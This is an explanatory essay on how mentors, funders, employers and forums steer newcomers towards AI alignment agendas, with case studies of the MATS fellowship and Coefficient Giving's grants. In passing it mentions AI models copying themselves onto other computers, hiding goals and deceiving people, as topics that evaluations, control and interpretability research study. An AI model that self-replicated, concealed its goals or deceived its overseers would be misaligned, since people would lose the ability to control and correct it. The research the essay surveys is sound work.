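# How mentors, funders, employers, founders and forums influence which alignment agendas researchers join

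## What an alignment agenda is and why evidence rarely settles the choice

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems, including systems more capable than people, pursue what their developers or users intend. It belongs to the wider field of AI safety, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) write in *What Is AI Safety?* that no consensus has emerged on what makes a research topic part of that field. Most alignment researchers work within a research agenda, in which a group shares a problem, a family of methods and an argument for why solving the problem would help.

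People entering the field pick or drift into an agenda before anyone can measure how much any agenda reduces the risk from AI. So they rely partly on mentors, funders, employers, the field's founders, forum users, and peers. Social influence here means any effect that other people or institutions have on the choice of agenda, whether or not it carries information about the agenda's merit.

Agendas are partly social groupings. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a yearly survey by the group Arb Research, sorts about 700 papers, posts and organisations into agendas. It groups work by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators". Its example of a very coherent agenda is the Circuits work at Anthropic, an AI company. It puts "iterative alignment", in which companies repeatedly adjust the models they build, at the other extreme. That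 work has hundreds of contributors and no leader. Joining the Circuits work means joining particular colleagues, whereas a person can do iterative alignment for years without thinking of it as an agenda.

### Four agendas

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts and computations. They break a trained model into components, describe what these compute together, and test whether they cause the behaviour. Ortega, Mavor-Parker and colleagues expect progress here to give people greater assurance about how AI systems will behave (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025).

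Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Companies already use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, RLHF is useful because people often find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. When judging is also too hard, researchers have proposed aids such as debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer in front of a human judge.

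Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on goals, decisions and reasoning in idealised agents. Its practitioners think that aligning a system far more capable than people may require clearer definitions of agency, optimisation and abstraction than anyone has now. People working on tiling agents, a neighbouring topic, study how an aligned system could rewrite itself into an unaligned one and what would prevent it.

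Evaluations of dangerous capabilities test whether a model could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by copying itself onto other computers. The tests do not make a model safer. The case for them is that developers and governments need to know what a model can do before deciding how to guard or restrict it.

### How many people work on what

In the latest full count of the field, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that there were about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety in September 2025 and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. He fitted a growth rate of 21 per cent a year for technical work. If that is right, at least one technical researcher in six has been in the field for less than a year, so newcomers' choices of agenda quickly change the make-up of the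 field.

Counts by agenda are much rougher. The table compares sums from McAleese's list of organisations with the estimates in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, the database that accompanies Arb's review. "Sparse coding" there means breaking a model's internal activity into simpler features that people can interpret.

| Agenda | FTEs, from McAleese's list | FTEs, from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety | Papers and posts in the same database |
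|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 122 (all interpretability) | Reverse engineering 100–200; sparse coding 50–100 | 33; 44 |
| Scalable oversight | No separate figure | Weak-to-strong generalisation 2–20; debate, no figure | 4; 6 |
| Agent foundations | 8 | No figure | 10 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 100 (all evaluations) | Capability evaluations, over 100 | 34 |

McAleese gives each organisation a single category, so all 40 people he counts at Anthropic appear under interpretability, and scalable oversight is placed in a miscellaneous category. An academic who works on technical safety objected that the count covers people at self-described AI safety organisations and misses many others, and McAleese largely agreed. Arb's reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and a commenter from AE Studio reported that the entry on the company's work contained invented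 titles.

The sources also disagree about whom to count. Arb's reviewers count more than 500 people in iterative alignment alone, nearly as many as McAleese finds in the whole technical field, because he counts only 15 people at OpenAI and 30 at Google DeepMind. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guesses that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The counts vary so much that only large differences are informative. One that remains after every correction is that McAleese's list, even without Anthropic, has about ten people in interpretability for each one in agent foundations.

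### Why the evidence leaves the choice open

A newcomer can check a good deal herself, for example by rerunning an interpretability experiment or seeing whether debate helped human judges on a set of test questions. But each agenda also depends on a theory of impact, the steps by which its researchers expect their work to reduce risk from AI, and she can't check most of those steps. In Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering*, they run from a "circuit diagram" of a model to predictions of how it will act in new situations, then to auditing it or safely changing its goals. An experiment on one present-day model provides evidence about the early steps.

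Evidence rarely settles the choice, partly because the systems of most concern may not exist yet. Many of the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) expected the first human-level AI to be a larger, modified version of the language models they knew, while a smaller number thought it would take bigger breakthroughs. Language models have improved a lot since then, which supports the first view without proving it. The answer matters because methods that work on one kind of AI may not work on another. Researchers on one small theoretical agenda in Arb's review argue that today's methods for reading and steering a model's internals would not carry over to AI built on a different kind of computation. A method can also depend on many assumptions about future systems all being true. The theory of change in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Inference-time* (2025), an entry on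 steering models while they run, rests on roughly ten assumptions, most of which nobody choosing a first project can test. They include that language models might scale to general intelligence, that a model will find it hard to deceive people without practice, and that alignment is "a superficial feature".

Feedback is slow too. Scalable oversight has a well-designed test, sandwiching, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe. Researchers pick a task on which the model does better than the supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor uses the oversight method to try to get good work out of the model, and the expert grades the result. This gives real evidence, but only for tasks that have experts, and the agenda matters most for tasks that have none. Weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises a stronger one, has a similar delay. Its theory of change, in Shallow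 Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025), includes tracking whether the techniques fail as capabilities increase, so some results have to wait for models that nobody has trained yet.

Experts also disagree about what would count as progress. Within interpretability, some researchers want to reverse-engineer a model completely. Others, whose approach is described in Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), prefer light tools that do measurably well on proxy tasks, such as detecting a hidden goal. A probe that detects the goal but explains nothing else about the model is a success under the pragmatic approach, but at best a small step towards complete reverse-engineering. Senior people can also appear to draw opposite lessons within weeks of each other. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*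 (2025) recounts that in March 2025 Google DeepMind researchers announced they were deprioritizing sparse autoencoders, their leading interpretability method, and that in April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on interpretability. The two positions are compatible, since one concerns a method and the other a whole agenda, but a student looking to them for guidance would have found them hard to interpret.

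The disagreement extends beyond interpretability. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled its attendees, and *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. Their estimates of the chance that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. In memos for the event, some people wrote that alignment could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying signs in recent models, while others wrote that current models are meaningfully misaligned. Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2032 tended to favour spending more on the risk of a takeover by misaligned AI, while those who expected it later tended to favour spending less. One critic complained that most of the guests came from a single intellectual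 cluster that accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of the thinking on the subject. If he is right, the field as a whole probably disagrees even more.

### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

The philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished two judgements, either of which could be called "choosing" a theory. A scientist may accept a theory, which roughly means treating it as established, or may find it worth pursuing, which means worth the time and money needed to develop it. *Rationally warranted promise* treats these as two contexts in which scientists appraise theories. In *Theory Pursuit* (online 2023), Whitt gives the example of chemists who developed John Dalton's atomic theory for much of the nineteenth century while openly saying they were reluctant to accept it.

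Joining an alignment agenda means deciding that it is worth pursuing. A researcher can spend two years on debate while thinking it will probably fail, if the chance of success, or what she would learn from failure, justifies the time. This is a lower standard than accepting that the agenda will work, and different considerations count towards it, including her skills, the available supervision and how many people already work on the problem. Some of these are facts about other people, which is one reason social influence on a choice does not by itself show that the choice was mistaken.

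Researchers still need a standard for deciding what to pursue, and past success is a poor one. *What Should We Do in Science?* points out that a new research programme cannot have much success before someone develops it. Laudan proposed judging an idea by how quickly it solves problems. Later philosophers have proposed empirical fertility, conceptual viability and potential coherence, among other standards. In alignment, these standards can favour different agendas. Sparse coding, with 44 papers and posts in a year against 10 for agent foundations, looks strong on a crude version of Laudan's measure, though it also has far more people. A defender of agent foundations would reply that the problems people can solve quickly are the wrong ones to count. Lichtenstein (2021), in *(Mis)Understanding Scientific Disagreement*, suggests that some disputes over theory choice confuse whether a theory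 is successful with whether it is worth pursuing. Alignment researchers could likewise confuse the claim that an agenda will not work with the claim that nobody should work on it.

### From first reading to first job

Ines, an invented newcomer with a mathematics degree, begins with essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and follows the links to LessWrong, an online forum where much of the field's discussion takes place. At this stage, founders influence her through the problems they treat as central, and forums through the posts that other readers have voted up. She looks for a neutral overview of the field and finds that the overviews also come from insiders. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher, warns that it probably leans towards the areas its writer knows best. Coefficient Giving,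 the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for Arb's review and also funds many of the agendas in it.

Next she takes an introductory course. The reading list covers all four agendas, but several classmates are already replicating interpretability papers. She joins them because it is fun and they can help when her code breaks, an ordinary example of research fashion. She then applies to MATS, a fellowship that places people with established researchers. She has to apply to particular streams, each consisting of one mentor or group of mentors and the fellows who work on their topics. Her first choice is scalable oversight, but the mentor who accepts her works on evaluations.

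When the fellowship ends, the researcher needs six months' salary to finish her project, and a funder decides whether she gets it. She then needs a job. McAleese's list has about 100 people at three evaluation organisations and eight at the three agent foundations groups still active, so employers limit her options before she applies. One respondent to the summit survey thought most AI safety fellowships serve as internship programmes for the large AI companies.

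By this time Ines knows enough about evaluations to judge that agenda better than almost any adviser could. Getting a comparable first-hand view of scalable oversight would take her another year and might mean giving up a salary. She got her best evidence about an agenda only after her choice had become hard to reverse.

### Three ways an influence can work

Some of what happened to Ines gave her information about the agendas' merit. A mentor who has watched several projects fail knows things that she does not, and she may be right to adopt the mentor's view without checking the argument. How much she should defer depends on where the view came from. If her mentor, her funder and her favourite forum writer all took their opinion from the same essay, she has heard one opinion three times. The critic of the summit survey suspected a similar problem, because the organisers had recommended memos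 by prominent attendees, polled the group, and then reported what its leaders thought. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos.

Other influences change the practical benefits and drawbacks of a choice and can leave beliefs unchanged. A grant for evaluations lets someone work on them even if she still thinks scalable oversight matters more. A shift in funding helps show which kind of influence was at work, because a researcher who had followed the salary would switch with it, while one who had followed information would first need a new argument.

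An influence can also change who stays in the field, which shifts the balance between agendas even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose that 100 newcomers divide evenly between two agendas, and that there are jobs for 40 people in the first group but only 20 in the second. The first agenda now has two thirds of those who remain, and a later newcomer who takes that majority as evidence of merit will be misled. Closures affect headcounts in the same way. McAleese marks MIRI's technical research, with 10 positions, as closed in 2024 and lists the institute again as an advocacy organisation. That change alone reduces agent foundations from 18 people to 8 in his table, regardless of what those researchers later thought of the mathematics.

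## Mentors: the MATS fellowship

MATS, the fellowship through which Ines found her mentor, runs for ten to twelve weeks and lets many fellows stay on afterwards. Its name originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security. MATS says it has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. That is not far below McAleese's estimate of the number of people working in technical AI safety, though some of the 500 have left the field and others work on policy. A programme this large can change how many researchers work on each agenda just by deciding who supervises whom.

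In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, organisers Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues pointed out that a cohort of about 60 people was joining a field of about 500 technical researchers. They wrote that they might steer the field without meaning to if they backed too many mentors with the same style of research.

### From a pool of mentors to a set of projects

MATS picks mentors before it picks fellows. Its fullest account of how it does this covers winter 2024-25, when 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for a total of 223 fellows, though MATS expected to take only 80 fellows. Its staff are not experts in every branch of the field, so they listed about 100 possible advisors, invited about 30 and worked with the 12 who were available. The advisors mostly rated applicants in areas they knew. They gave each applicant an overall score from 1 to 10, suggested how many fellows the applicant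 should have, noted how confident they were and declared conflicts of interest. The median applicant got ratings from four advisors.

Mentor applicants with an average score of 7 or more were normally accepted. Between 5 and 7, MATS chose among applicants to vary the research, partly because it suspected that its advisors shared some biases. In neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialists' ratings. It set the cut-offs partly to end up with about 80 fellows, so whether a mentor with a score of 6 got any fellows could depend on how many places there were that year. It then decided how many fellows to offer each mentor, using the advisors' scores and suggestions and, for returning mentors, ratings from earlier fellows and MATS staff. MATS also accepted one late applicant who was very prominent in the field. It finished with 77 fellows because some mentors took fewer than they were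 offered.

A few opinions therefore carry a lot of weight. Six of the 12 advisors worked on interpretability, six on control and red-teaming (preventing a possibly misaligned system from doing damage, and attacking systems to find their weaknesses), three on scalable oversight and one on agent foundations. Most advisors worked in several fields, so these counts overlap. A commenter objected that such totals gave outsiders no way to audit what MATS calls its "chain of trust". MATS had kept the advisors anonymous to get franker ratings, but it later named ten of them, including Lee Sharkey and Neel Nanda, who had both been MATS mentors. MATS disregarded any ratings that advisors gave themselves. None of this suggests favouritism, but if a newcomer learns that MATS accepted a mentor and gave him five fellows, she should not count these as two independent endorsements, because both decisions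 probably relied on the same four advisors.

An unsigned analysis by MATS (2026) describes three stages of selection in the summer 2026 round. First, applicants chose broad tracks, and a language model screened out those who clearly fell short. Language models then scored the remaining applications against rubrics. Finally, people with high enough scores applied to individual streams, and each stream ranked the applicants it wanted. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied, 804 reached the streams, at least one stream ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers.

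Mentors often look for applicants who already have some background in the mentor's topic. In winter 2023-24, Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability, and another mentor, David Dalrymple, asked his for their favourite formal definition of a stochastic hybrid system. An applicant to a later cohort concluded in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* that research experience matters a fair bit, especially when it is close to the mentor's interests. So what applicants happened to read or replicate the year before affects which agendas they can join.

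Most fellows still get roughly what they ask for. Of the 108 people who accepted a place in summer 2026, 66 joined one of their top three streams, including 40 who joined their first choice, according to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*. Another 24 joined a stream they had ranked lower, and 18 joined one they hadn't ranked, often because they hadn't submitted a list. These figures don't show how many people changed agenda, since someone's first and fifth choices may both be interpretability streams.

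How much say fellows have in their project depends on the mentor. In summer 2023, about a quarter of fellows had complete control over their research direction, about a quarter were given a project or picked one from a list, and the rest were somewhere in between. The summer 2026 streams listed by MATS vary similarly. In an agent foundations stream, the mentor and fellows aim to agree on a topic by the second week, while in a cybersecurity stream the mentors assign the direction. In a combined "megastream", dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects, and fellows try some out for about a week before submitting their preferences.

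Fellows can apply for an extension after the main program. In spring 2024, MATS based its decisions on the mentor's endorsement, whether the fellow had secured outside funding, and the quality of a written research plan. It accepted 36 of the 50 applicants. The extension lasted four months then and now lasts six to twelve. MATS reports accepting roughly 80 per cent of applicants in recent cohorts. A fellow who joined a stream for twelve weeks can therefore spend well over a year on the work she started there.

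### One mentor with ten fellows

Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, supervised ten of the 63 MATS fellows in winter 2023-24, about a sixth of the cohort. The other mentors averaged between two and three fellows each.

Rocket and colleagues describe how he picked the ten. He gave 30 people a month of remote training in mechanistic interpretability, which ended with a research sprint in pairs, and he chose mainly on the results of the sprint. Another 14 people took the course knowing that they could not go further. About forty people therefore got a serious introduction to this agenda that winter because he was willing to teach it.

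The size of a single mentor's stream can matter as much as a change of policy. MATS estimated that 44 per cent of the cohort's research was on interpretability, which would be about 28 of the 63 fellows. Suppose that these included all ten of Nanda's fellows. If he had taken four, and MATS had given the other six places to mentors in other fields, the total would have been 22, or 35 per cent, the same share that MATS planned for its next cohort.

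MATS was short of money at the time and gave out places according to where one more fellow would add the most value. Giving Nanda ten places could therefore reflect his record as a teacher at least as much as MATS's view of interpretability. Some agendas have a mentor who can supervise ten people, while others have several who can each supervise one. An outsider who sees only the totals can easily mistake mentors' teaching capacity for the merit of their agendas.

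### Interpretability's share from cohort to cohort

MATS has counted its topics in several ways. The results are not interchangeable, so the table lists them separately. The last row uses MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, which sorts 34 empirical streams by topic, counts one under two topics, and leaves out Nanda's stream because he runs his own selection process.

| Cohort | What was counted | Interpretability | Evaluations | Oversight and control |
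|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects | About one fifth (mechanistic only) | About one third (with demonstrations) | No figure |
| Winter 2023-24 | Fellows' research | 44% | 18% (with demonstrations) | 17% |
| Winter 2023-24 | Fellows' talks | 52% (37% mechanistic) | No figure | No figure |
| Summer 2024, planned | Fellows' research | 35% | 17% (with demonstrations) | 27% |
| Winter 2024-25 | Fellows, by mentor's track | 23% | 22% | 31% |
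| Summer 2026 | Empirical streams | 8 of 34 | 11 of 34 (dangerous capabilities) | 13 of 34 |

The figures of 44 and 52 per cent describe the same people. The second is probably higher because a talk can feature interpretability even if the research isn't mainly about it. The most reasonable comparison over time is between 44, 35 and 23 per cent, which all describe fellows or their research, although the 35 per cent was a plan and the 23 per cent is based on the mentor's track. The two remaining tracks in winter 2024-25 were agency, which included agent foundations and had 13 per cent of fellows, and governance, which had 10 per cent.

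By summer 2026, the MATS cohort had grown to 120 fellows and 100 mentors, nearly twice the size of the one in which interpretability had a 44 per cent share. Its five tracks were empirical, theory, policy and strategy, technical governance, and compute infrastructure, and interpretability was mostly in the empirical track. Applicants could choose more than one track, and of the 126 who received offers, 107 had chosen empirical and 36 had chosen theory. MATS added tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations for the autumn 2026 cohort. It scheduled that cohort for 28 September to 4 December as part of a move to three cohorts a year.

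The fall in interpretability's share was deliberate. In their retrospective, Rocket and colleagues called mechanistic interpretability relatively over-represented and said they would shift places towards evaluations, scalable oversight and control. They argued that the value of adding a mentor depends on who else is in the programme, and they wanted a range of research that would still be useful if some agendas failed. Someone could think interpretability the most promising agenda and still agree, because a tenth interpretability mentor may add less than a second mentor in another field. Rocket and colleagues also considered whether a mentor already had plenty of junior researchers from elsewhere, in which case help from MATS would make less difference.

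MATS made the change through its choice of mentors. For winter 2024-25, interpretability drew 24 mentor applications, more than any other track, but MATS accepted only seven of them (29 per cent). In oversight and control, it accepted 11 out of 18 (61 per cent). Half of the advisors worked on interpretability, so if they had simply favoured their own field, its acceptance rate would probably have been higher. They may have rated many interpretability applicants below 7, or MATS may have passed over more of those with middling scores to keep variety. Average ratings for each track would show which explanation is right.

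### What applicants wanted and what mentors offered

In 2024 MATS published the research interests of 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors for its next two programmes, and interpretability came first in both groups. Many applicants wanted to work on it before any MATS mentor had selected them, for reasons that are part of that agenda's history, so the mentor pool was not the only cause of interpretability's large share of MATS places.

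The two groups did influence each other, though. Applicants knew what kind of mentors MATS had, and someone who wanted to do policy research would often have applied elsewhere. Akash, who works in AI policy, made roughly this point in a comment on the retrospective, arguing that a MATS cohort's interests result from the programme and its selection process. He contrasted MATS with the ERA fellowship, where two thirds of fellows were to work on governance or technical governance. Ryan Kidd, who co-wrote the retrospective with Rocket and colleagues, replied that MATS had tried to find governance mentors and mostly failed. It approached seven for summer 2023, and only one was interested. It later approached 25 researchers and asked them to spread the word, which produced seven more expressions of interest. Both could be right. MATS could not take mentors who didn't apply, but, as Kidd himself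 suggested, its reputation as a technical alignment programme may have been one reason they stayed away.

In the short run, the number of places in each agenda probably depends much more on mentors than on applicants, because MATS has far more applicants than it needs. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* puts the acceptance rate for first-stage applicants at 33 per cent in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. Completed applications grew from 1,184 for summer 2024 to about 2,200 for summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*. In summer 2026, 604 people applied to at least one of the eight interpretability streams in the table, and those streams ranked 41 of them. The 13 control and oversight streams had 627 applicants and ranked 59. The interpretability streams could still have filled their places if 200 fewer people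 had applied, though perhaps with slightly weaker fellows. Adding two interpretability mentors would have changed the mix of agendas immediately.

Applicants' interests matter more over several years, because some fellows become mentors. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda lists Arthur Conmy among the former fellows who now do interpretability research at frontier labs. Conmy has since run his own MATS stream, on testing interpretability techniques against current safety problems, and he also interviews people from Nanda's research sprint whom Nanda has no room for. An agenda that attracts many fellows in one year may therefore have more mentors a few years later. MATS can counteract this when it selects mentors, as it did in 2024. Its acceptance rate for mentors fell from 100 per cent in summer 2022 to 27 per cent for winter 2026.

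### Why let a mentor choose the topic

A good mentor can save a newcomer months. Researchers use a lot of knowledge that they would struggle to write down. An interpretability researcher who has seen many odd-looking graphs develops a sense of which ones are discoveries and which are bugs, and a beginner learns this by having a mentor look at her graphs every week. Mentors also know about failed projects, most of which nobody publishes. A newcomer who picks her topic from the published papers is likely to repeat some of these failures.

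Fellows' own reports are consistent with this. One told Rocket and colleagues that their work would have been much less valuable without their mentor's advice on research directions. In the same survey, 38 per cent called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. Fellows also rated their ability to choose and adjust a research direction 1.35 points higher, out of ten, at the end than at the start. But there was no comparison group, and people who have just spent ten weeks on something tend to think they have improved. More tellingly, in summer 2023 more fellows saw their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the programme than at the start, but the following winter the number fell over the course of the programme. Rocket and colleagues thought that the winter fellows had stuck to publishable projects, while earlier fellows had kept changing direction.

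Mentors also have limited time. Of those surveyed that winter, 74 per cent said mentoring took time from their usual projects. Mentors can give more supervision, and probably better supervision, when the fellow's topic is close to their own. A programme that let every fellow choose a topic freely would have to find mentors willing to supervise work they knew less about.

### The worry that a first project fixes a career

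A topic that suited a ten-week placement can become a researcher's speciality by default. Ines had hoped to work on scalable oversight, but she needs her mentor's endorsement for the extension, so she continues with evaluations. Her first paper and her mentor's reference are both about evaluations. When she looks for a job, evaluation teams can judge her by her past work, but oversight teams have to guess how well she would do. Each step is sensible, and she never has to decide that evaluations matter more than oversight.

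Kidd wrote that fellows would generally prefer to continue with their current agenda, and that the strong selection they went through to work on it might be enough to explain this. Nanda wrote that fellows often, but not always, want to stay in the field they worked on at MATS. Neither gave figures, but in the call for applications that names Conmy, Nanda says that he has mentored 50 junior researchers and that seven now do interpretability at frontier labs. At least seven of the 50 therefore stayed with the agenda, and others may work on it at universities or in smaller organisations.

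Trainees would also stay with their mentor's agenda if the selection worked well. Nanda's applicants had to do ten hours of interpretability research before he accepted them, and the trainees then did several more weeks, so people who disliked it had plenty of chances to leave. Jay Bailey, a trainee from an earlier round whom Nanda did not select for the in-person phase, said the training had helped him work out whether he wanted to pursue interpretability in the long term.

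The clearest sign that momentum matters comes from the fellows in the 2024 extension. Almost all of them joined because they were excited to continue their research, and they generally felt they had only just got going in the first ten weeks. Towards the end, MATS surveyed 16 of them about their uncertainties. At least 60 per cent were unsure about their career direction, and one question that came up was which research agendas are most promising. Some of them had therefore spent about half a year on an agenda without being convinced it was the best one. This need not be a mistake. In Laudan's terms, they were pursuing a line of work without having accepted it, and finishing a half-done project is often a good use of four months. It becomes a problem later, when researchers finish each project out of habit and no longer ask which agenda is most promising.

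If first projects do set the direction of careers, existing agendas gain the most, because those are the ones with mentors. *The bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* describes the programme as mainly producing "Iterators", researchers who advance an agenda through repeated experiments. The share of fellows strongly inclined towards "Connector" work, linking ideas and developing new agendas, seems to have fallen, although their number has probably risen as cohorts have grown. The decline in share could be due to how mentors choose fellows, who applies, or what employers want.

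### What the alumni surveys can and cannot settle

MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. This figure covers the whole field, so it does not measure how many fellows changed agendas.

MATS received 123 responses to a survey from the third quarter of 2025 and could break down 106 of them by cohort. In every cohort, at least 83 per cent were recorded as working at an AI safety organisation. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 people named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skill was the most common answer, but the other three together were named more than twice as often, and each could make it easier to stay in the mentor's field than to leave it.

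The respondents chose to answer and, according to the analysis, lean towards engaged and successful alumni. Some of its numbers also look odd. It lists all four respondents from the 2024 extension as being at a frontier lab, but when MATS followed up 18 people from that extension in late 2024, one had joined a frontier lab, in a role outside safety. Others may have been hired after that. But most cohorts show large majorities both at safety organisations and at frontier labs, so the categories must overlap a good deal or contain errors.

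Of the 18 people in that follow-up, 11 (61 per cent) were working full-time on AI safety. The extension had 36 fellows, so the true share could be anywhere from 31 per cent, if none of the other 18 were doing so, to 81 per cent, if all of them were. The real figure is probably far from both extremes, but the survey alone can't rule them out. Even a complete survey of employers would not show whether people had stayed with their first topic, which is what matters for the worry about lock-in.

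MATS already has much of the data for a better test of whether a first placement has a lasting effect. It could find applicants who ranked an interpretability stream first and an evaluations stream second, and whom mentors in both fields rated about equally. Some of them will have gone to evaluations only because the interpretability stream was full. Three years later, MATS could compare what they were working on with the work of those who got into interpretability. The first placement would have had a large lasting effect if most people had stayed in the field where they were placed, and little if the two groups had spread across the agendas in similar proportions. A single cohort would contain few such applicants, so MATS would need to pool several cohorts. It could also draw lots between applicants whom a stream's mentors consider equally good, which would remove the suspicion that the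 mentors had noticed some difference between them.

A strong effect would not necessarily be a bad one. Fellows might stay in evaluations because they had become good at it and had learned that it was more useful than they had thought. MATS could ask them, before the placement and again years later, which agenda they would work on if salary and job prospects were the same everywhere. Fellows who had come to prefer evaluations would name it the second time, while those who were stuck there would still name interpretability. Testing the case for mentor-led choice would require a separate comparison between fellows with assigned topics and equally able fellows who chose freely, with outside researchers judging the work without knowing which group produced it.

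## Funders: Coefficient Giving and short grants

A MATS fellow who wants to continue her project may need a grant, and most philanthropic money for AI safety comes through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who still provide most of its money. It changed its name in 2025 because it was working with more outside donors. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, it directed over $200 million from those donors that year across all its causes.

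The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people looking for grants, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025, a little under three quarters of the total. The other funders listed gave about $150 million. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice because one funder gave it to another. The digest also leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. For 2026 it estimates $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and nearly $800 million from the rest. It attributes most of the increase among the other funders to the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. If that is right, Coefficient Giving's share will fall to about 56 per cent even though its giving will more than double.

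Coefficient Giving itself reports similar growth in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Funders differ even more in the size of their grants. The averages below come from dividing the digest's totals by its counts of grants.

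| Funder | Given in 2025 | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 226 | $1.8 million |
| SFF, funded by Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | 89 | $390,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 27 | $370,000 |
| Manifund, an open grants platform | $6 million | 234 | $26,000 |

A newcomer who needs six months' salary is more likely to fit the bottom row than the top one. She could also try the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000, although the digest warns of delays. Coefficient Giving probably affects her choice of agenda more through the organisations it funds than through any grant to her. Its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which is known for its work on AI control. As a result, someone looking for a job next year will probably find more openings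 in control.

Few people make these decisions. A recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, says a new grantmaker would probably move over $30 million in the first year, which is close to SFF's total giving in 2025. The figure is plausible for an organisation that plans to give away $1 billion with a staff of about 70, though recruiters have a reason to make a job sound important. A typical grant there now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

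### The request for proposals of February 2025

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited applications for technical safety research and listed 21 research areas in five clusters. The funder expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months. It starred the areas it was most eager to fund and put a dagger on those where it would set a high bar, and it encouraged anyone considering several areas to avoid the daggers and ideally pick a star.

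| Cluster | Areas | Starred | Daggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Most of the stars went to attempts to make today's models misbehave, or to tests of whether safety methods survive such attempts. Interpretability and related topics had the longest list of areas but only one star, for using knowledge of a model's internals on realistic tasks. For research on how models represent features, Open Philanthropy wanted alternatives to sparse autoencoders, which it described as the most widely studied approach. A month later, Google DeepMind's researchers said they were deprioritizing sparse autoencoders. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, has partly blamed grantmakers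 for the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*. In this call, at least, Open Philanthropy was steering researchers away from the most popular method.

Scalable oversight appeared within other areas, for instance in a request to stress-test debate. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities had a separate call. Agent foundations had no entry of its own. The two closest areas were conceptual research on the risks from powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and both were marked with daggers.

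Open Philanthropy marked these topics with daggers, but wrote in the same document that it was far from confident that any existing technique would still work on systems much more capable than people, and that the problem seemed to need fundamental research. The daggers therefore did not mean that it thought the topics unimportant. A funder can believe fundamental research is needed and still expect most proposals for a new approach to be poor, or doubt that it could recognise the good ones. Open Philanthropy also warned that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with", so a newcomer who reads the stars as a ranking of agendas by merit is reading more into them than it intended.

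The call is better evidence of what Open Philanthropy wanted to fund than of what it funded. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a fellowship stream run by the funder's technical safety team, reports that the team made over $150 million in grants in 2025. This is almost four times the call's planned budget, but the total doesn't separate grants made through the call from the rest. Open Philanthropy had said it could spend substantially more than $40 million if the applications were good enough. Without a breakdown by area, these totals don't show whether the starred topics got most of the money.

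### A government fund with a different list

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) started its Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says UK AISI deliberately chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. These included information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, learning theory and cognitive science, alongside more familiar subjects such as interpretability and AI control.

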